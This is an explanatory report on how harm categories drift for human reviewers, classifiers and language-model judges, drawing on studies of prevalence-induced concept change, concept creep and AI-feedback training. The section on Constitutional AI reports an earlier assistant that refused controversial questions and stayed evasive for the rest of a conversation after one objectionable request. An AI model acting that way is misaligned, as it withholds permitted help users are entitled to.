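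The theory also predicts that making the rare harmful messages more extreme would cancel the effect, because they would stretch the range and a borderline message would move down within it. In this example, the boundary would stay near 0.60 if the worst messages scored about 2.3 on the same scale instead of 1. Levari tested this prediction in 2022, and according to Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, extending the range of the rare category so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position reduced or eliminated the shift. This is good evidence for the comparison account, because rarity alone should have produced the same shift whether or not the range was extended.

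It doesn't rule out other accounts in which earlier cases influence later ones. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, Mühlbauer replicated the shift with blue stimuli in two experiments. Range-frequency theory predicted its size and timing, but so did criterion-setting theory, which was developed to explain how judgments depend on the ones before them. In a separate task, people rated how similar colours were without naming them. Their ratings also depended on the mix of colours, so the mix can affect how people compare colours as well as which word they choose.

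Labellers sometimes notice such effects in themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next seemed less subjective than it otherwise might have.

The effect also varies between people and between topics. Ammalainen and Eppinger, in *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite earlier work in which older adults in particular did not show it. Levari and colleagues tested only Harvard students, so their results can't show how common the effect is among professional data labelers.

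### Feedback reverses the direction

Decades of research on searching for rare targets had found the opposite. When guns and knives become rare in simulated airport X-rays, for example, people miss more of them and seem to narrow their idea of what counts as a target. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suspected that feedback explained the difference, because participants in many of the search experiments learned after each trial whether they were right.

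Researchers repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, in either order. In both conditions, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the other 400. As blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they received feedback and more dots blue when they didn't.

An example shows why feedback could have this effect. Suppose someone judges 100 dots and gets 10% of each kind wrong.

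| Blue dots | Times the person says "blue" | Blue dots missed | Other dots wrongly called blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 of 100 | 18 | 1 | 9 |

Without feedback, the person can notice only that they now rarely answer "blue". This could mean that there are fewer blue dots or that they have become too strict. If they suspect they are too strict, they will say "blue" more often. With feedback, they learn that nine of their ten mistakes were dots they wrongly called blue, so they say "blue" less often. In each case, they move the boundary to correct an apparent error.

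In a second experiment, 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy. The rounded category again contracted when people received feedback. Without feedback, it expanded only among people who did the no-feedback part first. Those who had just finished the part with feedback kept their strict boundary.

In both experiments, feedback mostly changed where people put the boundary between the two kinds and had little effect on how well they could tell them apart. This shift resembles the cut-off fault in Takahashi's self-trained classifiers.

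### Labelling skin lesions and blood cells

Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, tested the same effects on an app where people label medical images in contests for cash prizes. This setting is closer to commercial labelling than a laboratory task with dots is. Over six days, 803 people made more than 300,000 decisions about whether a skin lesion was a melanoma (a form of cancer) or a harmless mole. Each contest had 80 images, either 50% or 20% of them melanomas, and people received feedback on every answer or on none.

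With feedback, people were more reluctant to call a lesion cancer when cancer was rare, and they missed more melanomas. Without feedback, they were very slightly more willing to call a lesion cancer when cancer was rare, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each group saw a fixed share of melanomas within a contest, so melanomas did not become rarer as the dots did.

Contests with feedback also affected people's judgments in the next contest. People became less willing to call something cancer after a contest with few melanomas, and more willing after one with many. These effects showed no sign of fading when the next contest came hours or days later. Contests without feedback had no clear effect on later ones. A company that trains its labellers with feedback on an even mix of cases may therefore be setting the boundary they will use in real work, where harmful cases are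 much rarer.

*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports a similar task in which 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for the abnormal blood cells found in leukaemia. When these cells fell from 50% to 20% of the images, both groups narrowed the category if they received feedback, the professionals less than the novices. Neither group shifted significantly without feedback.

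These researchers consider expansion the less consistent of the two effects, and most reliable when there is no clear standard for a correct answer. The standards for "blue" and "unethical" are less clear than the standard for "cancerous". Reviewers applying a harm policy would therefore be more likely to widen the parts that call for judgment than the factual parts.

Knowing the prevalence also affects how people judge. In earlier work that the blood-cell study reviews, Trueblood and others told people the share of abnormal cells at the start of each block, and people narrowed the category even without feedback. In Levari's second study, people were warned only that blue dots would become less common. Telling reviewers roughly how common violations are might therefore keep them from widening the category, but it could also make them miss more violations.

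Search tasks provide stronger evidence of narrowing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for a target among other items. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare. The shift was about twice the natural variation between people, though publication bias may have exaggerated it. Feedback on every trial made the shift larger, but people still tended towards narrowing on average without feedback. A newer experiment in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) did find a reversal. The 106 people who received feedback missed more rare targets, while the 98 who received none reported more targets that weren't there.

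### Why classifiers favour the common class

A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible has the same reason to narrow a rare category as a person with feedback. Suppose that the scores of acceptable messages form a bell curve centred on 0.40 and those of harmful messages form one centred on 0.80, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The boundary with the fewest mistakes is

0.60 + 0.056 · ln(acceptable share / harmful share)

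where 0.60 is the midpoint and 0.056 is the variance divided by the distance between the centres. With equal shares, the logarithm is zero and the boundary is at 0.60. If harmful messages are a tenth of the total, it moves to 0.72. The table shows what this does to 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| Boundary | Harmful messages missed | Acceptable messages flagged | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
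| 0.60 | 9 | 82 | 91 |
| 0.72 | 31 | 14 | 45 |

The move halves the number of mistakes but more than triples the number of harmful messages that get through. Training on a rare category while counting all mistakes equally therefore tends to narrow the category, even with perfect labels. Giving missed violations more weight in training can offset this. In self-training, unequal class sizes can narrow the rare class further with each generation.

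Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a neural network would behave like Levari's participants. They used a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes its inputs in order and can retain information from earlier ones. It had one hidden unit and took sequences of five numbers between 0 and 1. Each number belonged to one of two categories, depending mainly on whether it was above 0.5. They trained the network on 1,000 examples. In the first half, high and low numbers were equally common, and in the second half only a tenth were high.

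The researchers then tested the network without feedback on a set in which high numbers were rare. It correctly identified 100% of cases in the common class and 61% in the rare one. They conclude that the network favoured the common class, the opposite of what people did in the dot task.

The recall figure is weaker evidence of narrowing than it appears. The researchers generated labels from a probability curve, so a number such as 0.45 was labeled "high" about 27% of the time. If the test labels came from the same curve, about 155 in every 1,000 would be "high", and 62 of those would be for numbers below 0.5. The test set contained 161 "high" labels among 999 cases. A classifier with its boundary fixed at 0.5 would miss those 62 and have a recall of about 0.60. Networks trained on other mixes of numbers gave similar results, as expected if the boundary had hardly moved. The experiment does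 show that the network didn't widen the rare category, because almost everything it put in that category belonged there.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because the network learned from correct labels after high numbers became rare, whereas Levari's participants never saw a correct label. The network was more like the participants in Lyu's feedback condition, who also narrowed the category.

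We can infer little about large language models from this result. Albrecht and Spektor report that larger versions of their network behaved similarly, but each version learned a single threshold from scratch. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, can read a written definition of the category, and can compare a message with others in its prompt. It might imitate human judgments, including their dependence on context. It also does not retrain itself while it labels a batch, so any change within the batch must come from what it has just read or written.

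### Language models that judge cases in sequence

Developers often put many items into one prompt to save money, which lets the model compare them. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals one after another, in 200 different random orders. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. The other two models showed similar patterns.

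Part of this gap arises because, once a model has rejected one of the 30 proposals, the remaining 29 are slightly better on average. If each proposal always received the same verdict, this effect alone would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 percentage points. The measured gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so verdicts probably also depend somewhat on the previous verdict.

The model shifts in the same direction as people who get no feedback. It is slightly more likely to reject a proposal after accepting the previous one, and when bad proposals are rare, most verdicts follow an acceptance. But if only the last verdict mattered, a fall in rejections from 50% to 6% of verdicts would make the model at most about 3 percentage points more likely to reject a given proposal. Longer runs of acceptances might have a larger effect, but presenting a fixed set of proposals in random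 orders is a poor test of that.

Batching can also bias a model toward one answer. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answered "true" more often when it judged criteria in batches, whether or not "true" was correct. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. In a labelling pipeline, a bias toward "true" would widen the harmful category if the model judged the statement "this message is harmful", and narrow it if the statement were "this message is acceptable".

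A model's earlier scores can influence it even when it judges one item at a time. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines pipelines that leave a previous score in the prompt, for instance when a model rates a revised answer. Developers can keep earlier scores and other messages from influencing a model by having it judge each message in a fresh prompt that contains neither, but they can't do the same with people, who remember the last message.

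Levari's design would also work on language models. Researchers could place the same borderline messages among many harmful ones, then among few, and compare the model's verdicts with those it gives when each message has its own prompt. If the verdicts differed between the two mixes, that would show that the model's boundary depends on prevalence. Extending the range of the harmful messages would test whether the boundary shifts for the same reason as it does in people.

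### Labellers that err in different directions

Suppose harmful messages become rare on a platform where every labeller starts with a boundary at 0.60. Human reviewers who receive no feedback might widen the category to 0.50, while a classifier retrained on the new mix might narrow it to 0.70. A language model that judges each message in a separate prompt might stay at 0.60. These numbers are invented, but the evidence makes each direction plausible.

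If the developer measures the classifier against the reviewers, it seems to be off by 0.20, although half of that gap comes from the reviewers. Retraining the classifier to match them would move its boundary from 0.70 to 0.50, which is just as far from the original policy.

A majority vote would do better here. Any message above 0.60 gets at least two of the three votes, so the combined boundary stays where it started. But this depends on the language model, whose boundary lies between the other two. If it labeled messages in batches and widened the category by lowering its boundary to 0.52, the combined boundary would also move to 0.52.

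The reviewers' shift may not last, since Wolfe found no clear carry-over from contests without feedback. But the next model would still train on the labels they assigned while their category was wider, and it could pass the wider boundary on to later models.

Reviewers on a platform can affect how common violations are in the messages they see, whereas Levari's participants couldn't affect how common blue dots were because the researchers had set the mix in advance. If reviewers' wider labels train the filter to remove more messages, they will see fewer clear violations and may widen the category again. A lax filter could have the opposite effect by letting through more violations, which would make mild cases seem more acceptable to reviewers. Reviewers who judge by comparison could therefore push the boundary further in whichever direction it had already moved. A classifier that minimises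 mistakes on the remaining messages would tend to counteract this, because it narrows the harmful category as violations become rare.

The more reviewers rely on comparison, the further their part of the loop would lower the boundary. If they always flag the top 40% of what they still see, the boundary falls from 0.60 to 0.36 and then 0.22, as in the earlier example of a filter that flags a fixed share of posts. If they instead set the boundary halfway between this relative one and the 0.60 in the written policy, each widening still leads to another, but the steps shrink quickly. The boundary falls to 0.48, then 0.44, and levels off at about 0.43.

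One safeguard is to mix messages with agreed labels into the reviewers' work and tell them immediately when they get one wrong. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suggested this for medical images, but noted that nobody knew how well occasional feedback would work. The proportion of each category among the agreed cases would matter, because feedback also moves the boundary, as it did in the skin-lesion contests. Wolfe expects that some level of prevalence would not move the boundary, but the experiment tested only 20% and 50%.

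## Surveys and text archives on how concepts of harm have widened

The psychologist Nick Haslam (2016) introduced the term "concept creep" and argued that several concepts of harm had been widening for decades. Concept creep is a long-running example of harm categories shifting without AI. It also affects AI labelling directly, because the people who write policies and check labels learned their concepts in the societies where these concepts widened.

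### How "bullying" widened

Haslam examined six concepts: abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for aggression between children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone with less power. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how the concept has since widened in two directions.

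- Horizontal creep added new kinds of case, such as adults' behaviour at work, shunning, and intimidation online.
- Vertical creep added milder cases, such as acts that were unintentional or happened only once, and acts against someone of equal or higher power.

On the harmfulness scale used in earlier examples, vertical creep would lower the boundary from 0.60 to, say, 0.50. Horizontal creep needn't move the boundary on this scale, since threats from a colleague can be as serious as threats from a classmate.

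Only some of this widening would count as category drift. Nobody could bully a classmate online in the 1970s, so the term "cyberbullying" partly reflects a new kind of behavior. Researchers who stopped requiring bullying to be repeated may have done so on purpose, because a single attack can do lasting damage. The widening would be drift if people gradually began to apply "bullying" to milder acts without anyone deciding that they should.

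Haslam attributes the widening mainly to a growing sensitivity to harm, which he says reflects a liberal moral agenda. Another possible cause is that severe harm became rarer in Western countries, so milder cases stood out, as in prevalence-induced concept change. Concepts may also narrow as harm becomes more common. Haslam's article opens with US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's 1993 argument that Americans had responded to rising crime by treating once-deviant behaviour as normal.

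### Measuring breadth in text archives

Researchers can't ask people in 1975 which cases they would call bullying, so they study how writers used the word. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, measured breadth by how much the sentences containing a term differ from one another. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Then

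breadth = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of sentences

If three sentences about bullying all describe playground fights, their average similarity might be 0.75, which gives a breadth of 0.25. If they instead describe bullying on a playground, in an office and in a group chat, the average similarity might be 0.50, and the breadth would double to 0.50.

Baes and colleagues studied two archives, one of about 794,000 abstracts of psychology articles and the other of about 245,000 American texts, including novels, newspapers and television scripts. They sampled up to 50 sentences from each five-year period between 1970 and 2014, and repeated the sampling ten times. In the psychology archive, "mental health" and "mental illness" both appeared in increasingly varied sentences, but in the general archive, sentences containing "mental health" became less varied.

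The researchers also tracked a neutral control word, "perception", and its breadth rose in both archives. Part of the rise for the mental health terms may therefore reflect a change in the archives, such as psychologists writing about more varied topics. Trends were generally stronger for the mental health terms than for the control, so such a change probably isn't the whole explanation. But the measure can't show whether people apply a term to more cases or discuss the same cases in more ways.

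Changes in the words used near a term can make a shift in its meaning easier to interpret. Haslam and colleagues review earlier work showing direct evidence of horizontal creep in psychology abstracts, where "addiction" became less closely associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming.

In *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026), "abuse", "addiction", "harassment" and "trauma" ranked relatively high for change toward a more negative emotional tone, but "prejudice" moved much less. About 75% of all the words in the analysis also became more negative, so the shift isn't peculiar to concepts of harm and should be compared with the shift in ordinary words.

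### "Anxiety" and "depression" moved the other way

If a concept comes to include milder cases, the words around it should become milder too. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, tested this on texts from 1970 to 2018. They collected every word within five places of "anxiety" or "depression", and looked up how 1,827 Americans had rated such words for pleasantness and emotional arousal, each from 1 to 9. The severity of a word is

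severity = (10 − pleasantness) + arousal

The index runs from 2 for the calmest and most pleasant words to 18 for the most distressing. The average neighbouring word scored 7.9, while "disorder" scored 10.1 and "depression" 11.8. If "depression" replaced one average word in every 20 near "anxiety", the index for "anxiety" would rise by about 0.2.

The archives contained 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text. The researchers removed texts that mentioned the "Great Depression", which made up 14% of the general texts containing "depression". They predicted that severity would fall for both "anxiety" and "depression" in both archives, but it rose in all four cases. In the psychology archive, a straight-line trend explained 73% of the yearly variation for "anxiety" but only 15% for "depression". In the general archive, it explained 13%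 for "anxiety" and 34% for "depression".

Much of the rise came from clinical language. "Disorder" and "symptom" appeared more often near "anxiety" and "depression", which also appeared more often near each other. Xiao and colleagues conclude that writers increasingly treated both as medical conditions.

This result counts against the prediction, but it doesn't rule out vertical creep. Someone who calls ordinary exam nerves "symptoms of an anxiety disorder" is applying severe vocabulary to a mild case, which would raise the index even though the category had expanded. The same method had given the predicted result for "trauma" in psychology abstracts, where the surrounding words became milder.

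Writers may also compensate for a wider concept by adding qualifiers. From the 1990s, psychologists more often used words such as "severe" and "serious" to qualify "mental illness", though this use later declined. Baes and colleagues suggest that once the unmodified term covers milder conditions, writers need an extra word to single out the severe ones.

### The same patients under successive manuals

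Researchers can also apply a concept's written criteria to people instead of inferring its boundary from text. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists criteria for psychiatric diagnoses. A 2020 meta-analysis that Haslam and colleagues discuss combined studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions, from DSM-III in 1980 to DSM-5 in 2013, so any change in the number of diagnoses had to come from the criteria or how clinicians applied them.

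Diagnoses did not expand overall, although some did, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and some eating and substance use disorders. The lack of an overall expansion is the strongest evidence against the idea that every concept of harm has become easier to meet. However, the method can't detect horizontal creep from adding new disorders to the manual, which Haslam and colleagues think may have been more important.

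### Who holds broad concepts

People in the same society differ in what they count as harm. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, measured these differences with 40 short stories, ten each about bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one, a fifteen-year-old moves to another state and struggles to make friends. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that this was an example of trauma. A higher average over all 40 stories means that a participant has broader concepts of harm.

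People with a broad concept of bullying also tended to have broad concepts of the other three harms. The table shows how strongly overall breadth was related to other characteristics, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Characteristic | 301 US online workers | 339 psychology students |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern about harm | 0.44 | not measured |
| Political liberalism | 0.40 | 0.16 |
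| Empathic concern | not measured | 0.21 |
| Tendency towards negative emotions | not measured | 0.20 |
| Broad categories unrelated to harm | 0.22 | −0.12 |
| Age | −0.10, not significant | not analysed |

Women had somewhat broader concepts than men in both groups. Together, the characteristics in McGrath and Haslam's models explained 34% of the differences among the online workers, but only 12% among the students. The fifth row comes from questions such as whether yeast is an animal or chess is a sport. Its weak and inconsistent results suggest that broad concepts of harm don't simply come from a habit of drawing wide categories.

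McGrath and Haslam expected older people to keep the narrower concepts of harm from their youth, but found no significant evidence that they had. Older people may have widened their concepts along with everyone else. However, the researchers caution that 65-year-olds who do paid tasks online may be unusual for their age.

Age mattered more in a representative survey about depression. For *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* (2025), Reavley, Jorm and colleagues asked 6,142 Australians what, if anything, was wrong with a person called Sam. Among those who read that Sam was well but had a family history of depression, 20% answered "depression". The share was 31% when Sam was well but had been depressed before, and 48% when Sam had symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. People under 35 were more likely than those over 65 to answer "depression" when Sam had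 been depressed before or had mild symptoms.

Many people also missed depression where it was present, with only 69% naming it when Sam met the criteria for major depression and 77% when Sam also had suicidal thoughts. A lower threshold alone can't explain both kinds of error. Haslam and Tse (2025), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, therefore treat the breadth of a person's concept of mental illness as separate from their knowledge of it. The two are barely correlated.

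These surveys compare people at a single point in time, so they can't show that anyone's concept widened. Younger people may have learned a broader concept at school, or people may narrow their concepts as they age.

### How a wider concept might spread

The most obvious way for broader concepts of harm to spread is through professional definitions. Haslam, Vylomova and colleagues (2021), in *The Cultural Dynamics of Concept Creep*, argue that psychology helps to develop and spread these concepts. If so, changes in psychology abstracts should come before changes in general texts. Haslam and colleagues report that such delayed links were very scarce in some 40 years of text. The study of "anxiety" offers one example in the expected order, as "disorder" became common near the word in psychology in the 1990s and in general texts in the 2000s. This evidence is all correlational. Legal definitions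 might spread in a similar way, for instance when employers train staff to recognise harassment, but none of these studies tests this.

Advocates may deliberately widen a concept so that people condemn or treat more things. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls those who do this "opprobrium entrepreneurs". Their influence on whole societies has also been argued but not demonstrated, though an experiment has tested how advocates' material affects individuals. In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 215 young adults without a psychiatric diagnosis to one of three workshops. The first used information from ADHD advocacy organisations and a video by a well-known advocate. The second added a ten-minute lesson on how expecting symptoms can lead people to misread normal experiences. The third was about sleep.

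The table shows the share of respondents who chose 3 or more on a scale from 1 to 5 for the statement "I believe I have ADHD".

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the extra lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

The advocates' material clearly changed what people believed about themselves, and the extra lesson countered much of the effect. The percentages exaggerate how many people diagnosed themselves, because they count a 3, which is the midpoint of the scale. The researchers call the new beliefs false, but a few participants may have recognised a real problem. The screening test indicates a risk of ADHD at scores of 14 or more, and the study excluded only people who scored 18 or more.

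The media could spread broad concepts more widely than workshops can. Altmann, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of diagnostic labels on perceptions of marginal cases of mental ill-health*, list social media and awareness campaigns among the causes critics have proposed. Sandra and colleagues cite an experiment in which social media posts that normalised anxiety disorders made healthy people more likely to diagnose themselves. This is experimental evidence of an immediate effect on individuals, but the claim that social media have widened the concept across a society rests on correlations and argument.

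Evidence for peer influence is weaker. Baes and colleagues cite research on the spread of mental disorders in adolescent peer networks, but it is correlational and concerns diagnoses, not what adolescents count as a disorder. Diagnoses may cluster among friends because they share a stressful school, or because one person's diagnosis helps another get treatment they needed anyway. The ADHD workshops took place in groups, but the researchers discouraged discussion, so that study didn't test peer influence either.

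The last route comes closest to self-reinforcing drift. People who adopt a label may interpret more of their experiences through it and describe these to others. Their milder examples may then widen the concept, so that more people recognise themselves in it. *Psychiatric diagnosis on the edge* (2026) calls this "looping effect" a theoretical risk. The ADHD experiment supports only the first step. Participants did not report more symptoms a week later, and the experiment did not measure whether they influenced anyone else's concept.

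Text archives provide indirect evidence for another part of a loop. According to earlier analyses that Xiao and colleagues cite, the growing use of "trauma" contributed to the widening of the concept. A wider concept presumably also gives people more occasions to use the word. But the causal claim in these analyses is based on the order of changes in texts, and a growing concern about harm could drive both the increased use and the widening.

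### Teaching people a broad or narrow concept

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 1,819 Americans were taught about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment through marginal examples, severe examples or a mixture. Marginal examples made the harm seem less serious. A few minutes of teaching can therefore change how people judge a whole category, though the experiments don't show how long the change lasts.

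Examples can also narrow a concept. In *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*, Jones, Levari and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments, with 276 and 267 participants, in which American adults classified descriptions of events one after another. Seeing descriptions of traumatic events narrowed participants' concept of trauma, which fits the idea that people judge each case against others they have recently seen. Media coverage of severe harm might therefore narrow a concept, while campaigns about mild harm might widen it.

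The evidence that a broad concept makes people more vulnerable is less clear. In another experiment, researchers taught people a broad or narrow concept of trauma and then showed them a film clip of a mutilated corpse. Participants with broader concepts reacted more strongly and were more likely to call the clip a personal trauma. Haslam and colleagues present this as evidence that a broad concept can have lasting psychological effects. However, the teaching affected people's reactions only indirectly, through their concepts, and a tendency towards anxiety could explain both a broad concept and a strong reaction.

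### Recognition and dilution

Widening a concept can correct an earlier mistake. When people began to call severe neglect "abuse", they recognised that a child can suffer serious harm without being hit. Calling a severe gambling problem an addiction can help people get treatment. Haslam and colleagues also cite research in which people with broader concepts of mental disorder had more favourable attitudes to seeking help. Asian Americans held narrower concepts than white Americans on average, which partly accounted for their less favourable attitudes.

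Widening can have drawbacks as well as these benefits. If "trauma" covers both torture and a difficult house move, the word conveys less about what happened, and Dakin and colleagues' results suggest that people may take it less seriously. A wider category can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In the Australian survey, people who thought that a healthy Sam had depression were more willing to take medication if they were in Sam's position. Haslam and Tse add that young adults who diagnosed themselves with depression felt less control over it than equally depressed people who did not.

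Broad concepts of harm affect blame as well as concern for victims. In research reviewed by Haslam and colleagues, people with a broader concept of sexism were more likely to think that a woman in a story about workplace sexism deserved compensation and that the man deserved punishment. Whether this is progress or overreach depends on what the man did and how serious the consequences are. A definition that works well for deciding whether to offer someone support may be too wide for deciding whether to dismiss someone from a job.

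A platform could use a low threshold to offer help to someone who may be in distress and a higher one to suspend an account. If developers trained both systems on a single AI label, "harmful", they would lose this distinction.

### Comparing people with AI labellers

Each proposed social route has a rough counterpart in AI labelling.

| Route among people | Closest machine counterpart | Important difference |
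|---|---|---|
| Professional or legal definitions | A written policy | A new policy can change all new labels at once |
| Advocates | People who influence the policy or the training labels | The motives come from people |
| Media | The text used to train the language model | The model's weights stay fixed until the next training run |
| Peers | Other models that vote on labels | Copies of one model share its errors |
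| People who adopt a label | A model trained on its own labels | The label doesn't change the message |

With a written policy, developers can have the same model label the same messages under the old and new versions and count the differences. Studies of successive DSM editions made the same kind of comparison with patients, but developers can do it quickly. This separates the effects of a deliberate policy change from drift under an unchanged policy.

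Advocates try to widen a concept because they want recognition, treatment or punishment for more cases. A labelling model can drift without any motive, simply because of a limited sample or an unsuitable training rule. The company developing it may prefer a wide category if it fears bad publicity about a missed threat, or a narrow one if it fears losing users. Growing human concern about harm can therefore affect a model through its policy and labels, but it is no reason to expect models to widen the category when they train only on one another's output.

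Human concept creep can also reach a classifier through the text used to train its underlying language model. If each generation of classifiers starts from a newer language model, it may apply the label "trauma" in line with more recent usage. A test on old human-labelled messages would then show the category expanding even if the machine labels had not contributed. To check, developers could also train the older language model on the labels used to train the new classifier. If only the newer model shows the expansion, its starting weights are the likely cause.

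Human peers have more varied concepts than copies of one model. Suppose 100 people independently place a concept's boundary around 0.60, with a typical spread of 0.10. Their average will usually be within about 0.01 of 0.60. If 100 copies of a model all place the boundary at 0.50, their average is still 0.50. Variety doesn't protect against concept creep, though, because a cultural change that lowers everyone's boundary also lowers the average.

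People can also contest a wider definition by refusing to use the word that way or by arguing that it ignores an important difference. If a model learns only from its predecessor's labels, its training data contains none of these objections. Users can appeal when a filter removes their posts, but they have no reason to appeal when it lets them through. Appeals are therefore better at correcting a definition that has widened than one that has narrowed, unless the platform also collects reports of harmful posts that the filter missed.

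Adopting a diagnostic label can change how a person understands and reports their experiences. But labeling a message "harmful" doesn't change the message, although its writer may change what they post next after a model labels it.

Developers can run a classifier from two years ago and the current one on the same messages, then reinstate the older one if the category boundary has drifted. Researchers can't put today's questions to the public of 1980, and McGrath and Haslam's results suggest that older people may not have kept the concepts of that time. But restoring the older classifier doesn't remove the labels that later versions produced. Developers also need to have kept the old model, a record of which model assigned each label, and a set of old cases that people labelled at the time.

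## What can be observed in AI training pipelines now in use

Anthropic has used AI feedback to train its Claude chat models since 2023, so if such training moves a category's boundary, the shift may already be visible in released models. Outsiders can read what developers publish about their training, test how well AI labellers follow a definition, and compare how successive versions of a model answer the same requests.

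### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Constitutional AI, the 2022 method in which a model compares responses using written principles, was partly a response to overcautious human labels. Bai and colleagues had earlier used human feedback to train an assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so their labels widened the range of requests the assistant refused. The researchers hoped AI feedback would produce a model that explained its objections instead.

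Before the comparisons, a model writes its own training examples. It answers a harmful request, criticises the answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it, often several times. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the final rewrites, then trained it further with the AI comparisons. They did this once and did not use the finished model to label data for a successor.

When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material helps to train future versions. Each version's judgments can therefore influence the next. People still write the constitution and supply some of the feedback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, mentions both crowdworkers who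 choose between responses and synthetic data from other models, but it doesn't give the proportions, so outsiders can't calculate the human share.

Safety classifiers more often involve a single step, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's labels. The chain from the earlier Qwen models to Qwen3Guard to SafeAtlas has two steps, but it is a loop only if the labels are also used to train the models that produced them.

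Even a single round of training on AI-generated labels can reduce accuracy. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide whether a question about demographic groups requires recognising a real difference between them. The small models learned from explanations that a teacher model wrote. Accuracy after this stage was 68.2% when the teacher received the correct labels and 64.1% when it had to predict them. This doesn't show what a second or third round would do, or whether the errors favoured one answer.

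OpenAI points out that developers train ordinary classifiers on labelled examples without the policy text, so the classifiers have to infer the rules. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a written policy as input with each piece of content, so developers can change the rules without retraining. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test of several policies, against 43.2% for GPT-5. In its October 2025 technical report, OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Developers therefore have a reason to keep training on labels, even though the category boundary a classifier learns from them can move while the policy stays the same.

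Models also grade responses, both during training and in tests. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use the term "judge drift" for a fixed grader's loss of agreement with people as the conversations it grades change. They tested graders on streams of 500 turns from online shopping conversations, which people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalisation. Rewriting the grader's prompt using the human scores could restore agreement after a shift, but no method or schedule worked best everywhere. The experiment had human scores for every turn, which a company would rarely have.

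### Whose definition a labeller applies

A written policy can keep a category's boundary from shifting only if labellers apply it. A language model has already learned a concept of toxicity from its training before it reads a policy on toxic messages. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tests how far instructions can override that concept.

Researchers gave nine language models messages from five datasets, covering social media, gaming, news comments and an online forum. Each dataset had its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content and its own human labels. For each pairing of model and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 messages. The models first labelled the messages knowing only the category's name, then again with the definition, four labelled examples, or both.

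The definition changed 11.3% of the labels but raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. With a yes-or-no label, every change either corrects an error or introduces one, so these figures imply that the definition corrected about 65 errors per 1,000 messages and introduced about 48.

Across all the improved prompts, the models corrected 34.8% of their initial errors. They corrected about half when their stated confidence had been between 60% and 70%, but only 21% when it had been above 90%. Casanova and colleagues call this "decision stickiness".

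The models did respond to definitions, however. A definition taken from another dataset made them flag too few messages if it was narrow (by 7 to 12 percentage points) and too many if it was broad (by 9 to 13 points). Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong. Instructions therefore changed the share of messages the models flagged more readily than they corrected particular mistakes.

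The researchers measured the private definitions by asking each model to explain the category in its own words and comparing the answer with the dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to that definition tended to label more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. When the prompt included the dataset's definition, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that giving a model the definition reduces the influence of its private one but may not remove it.

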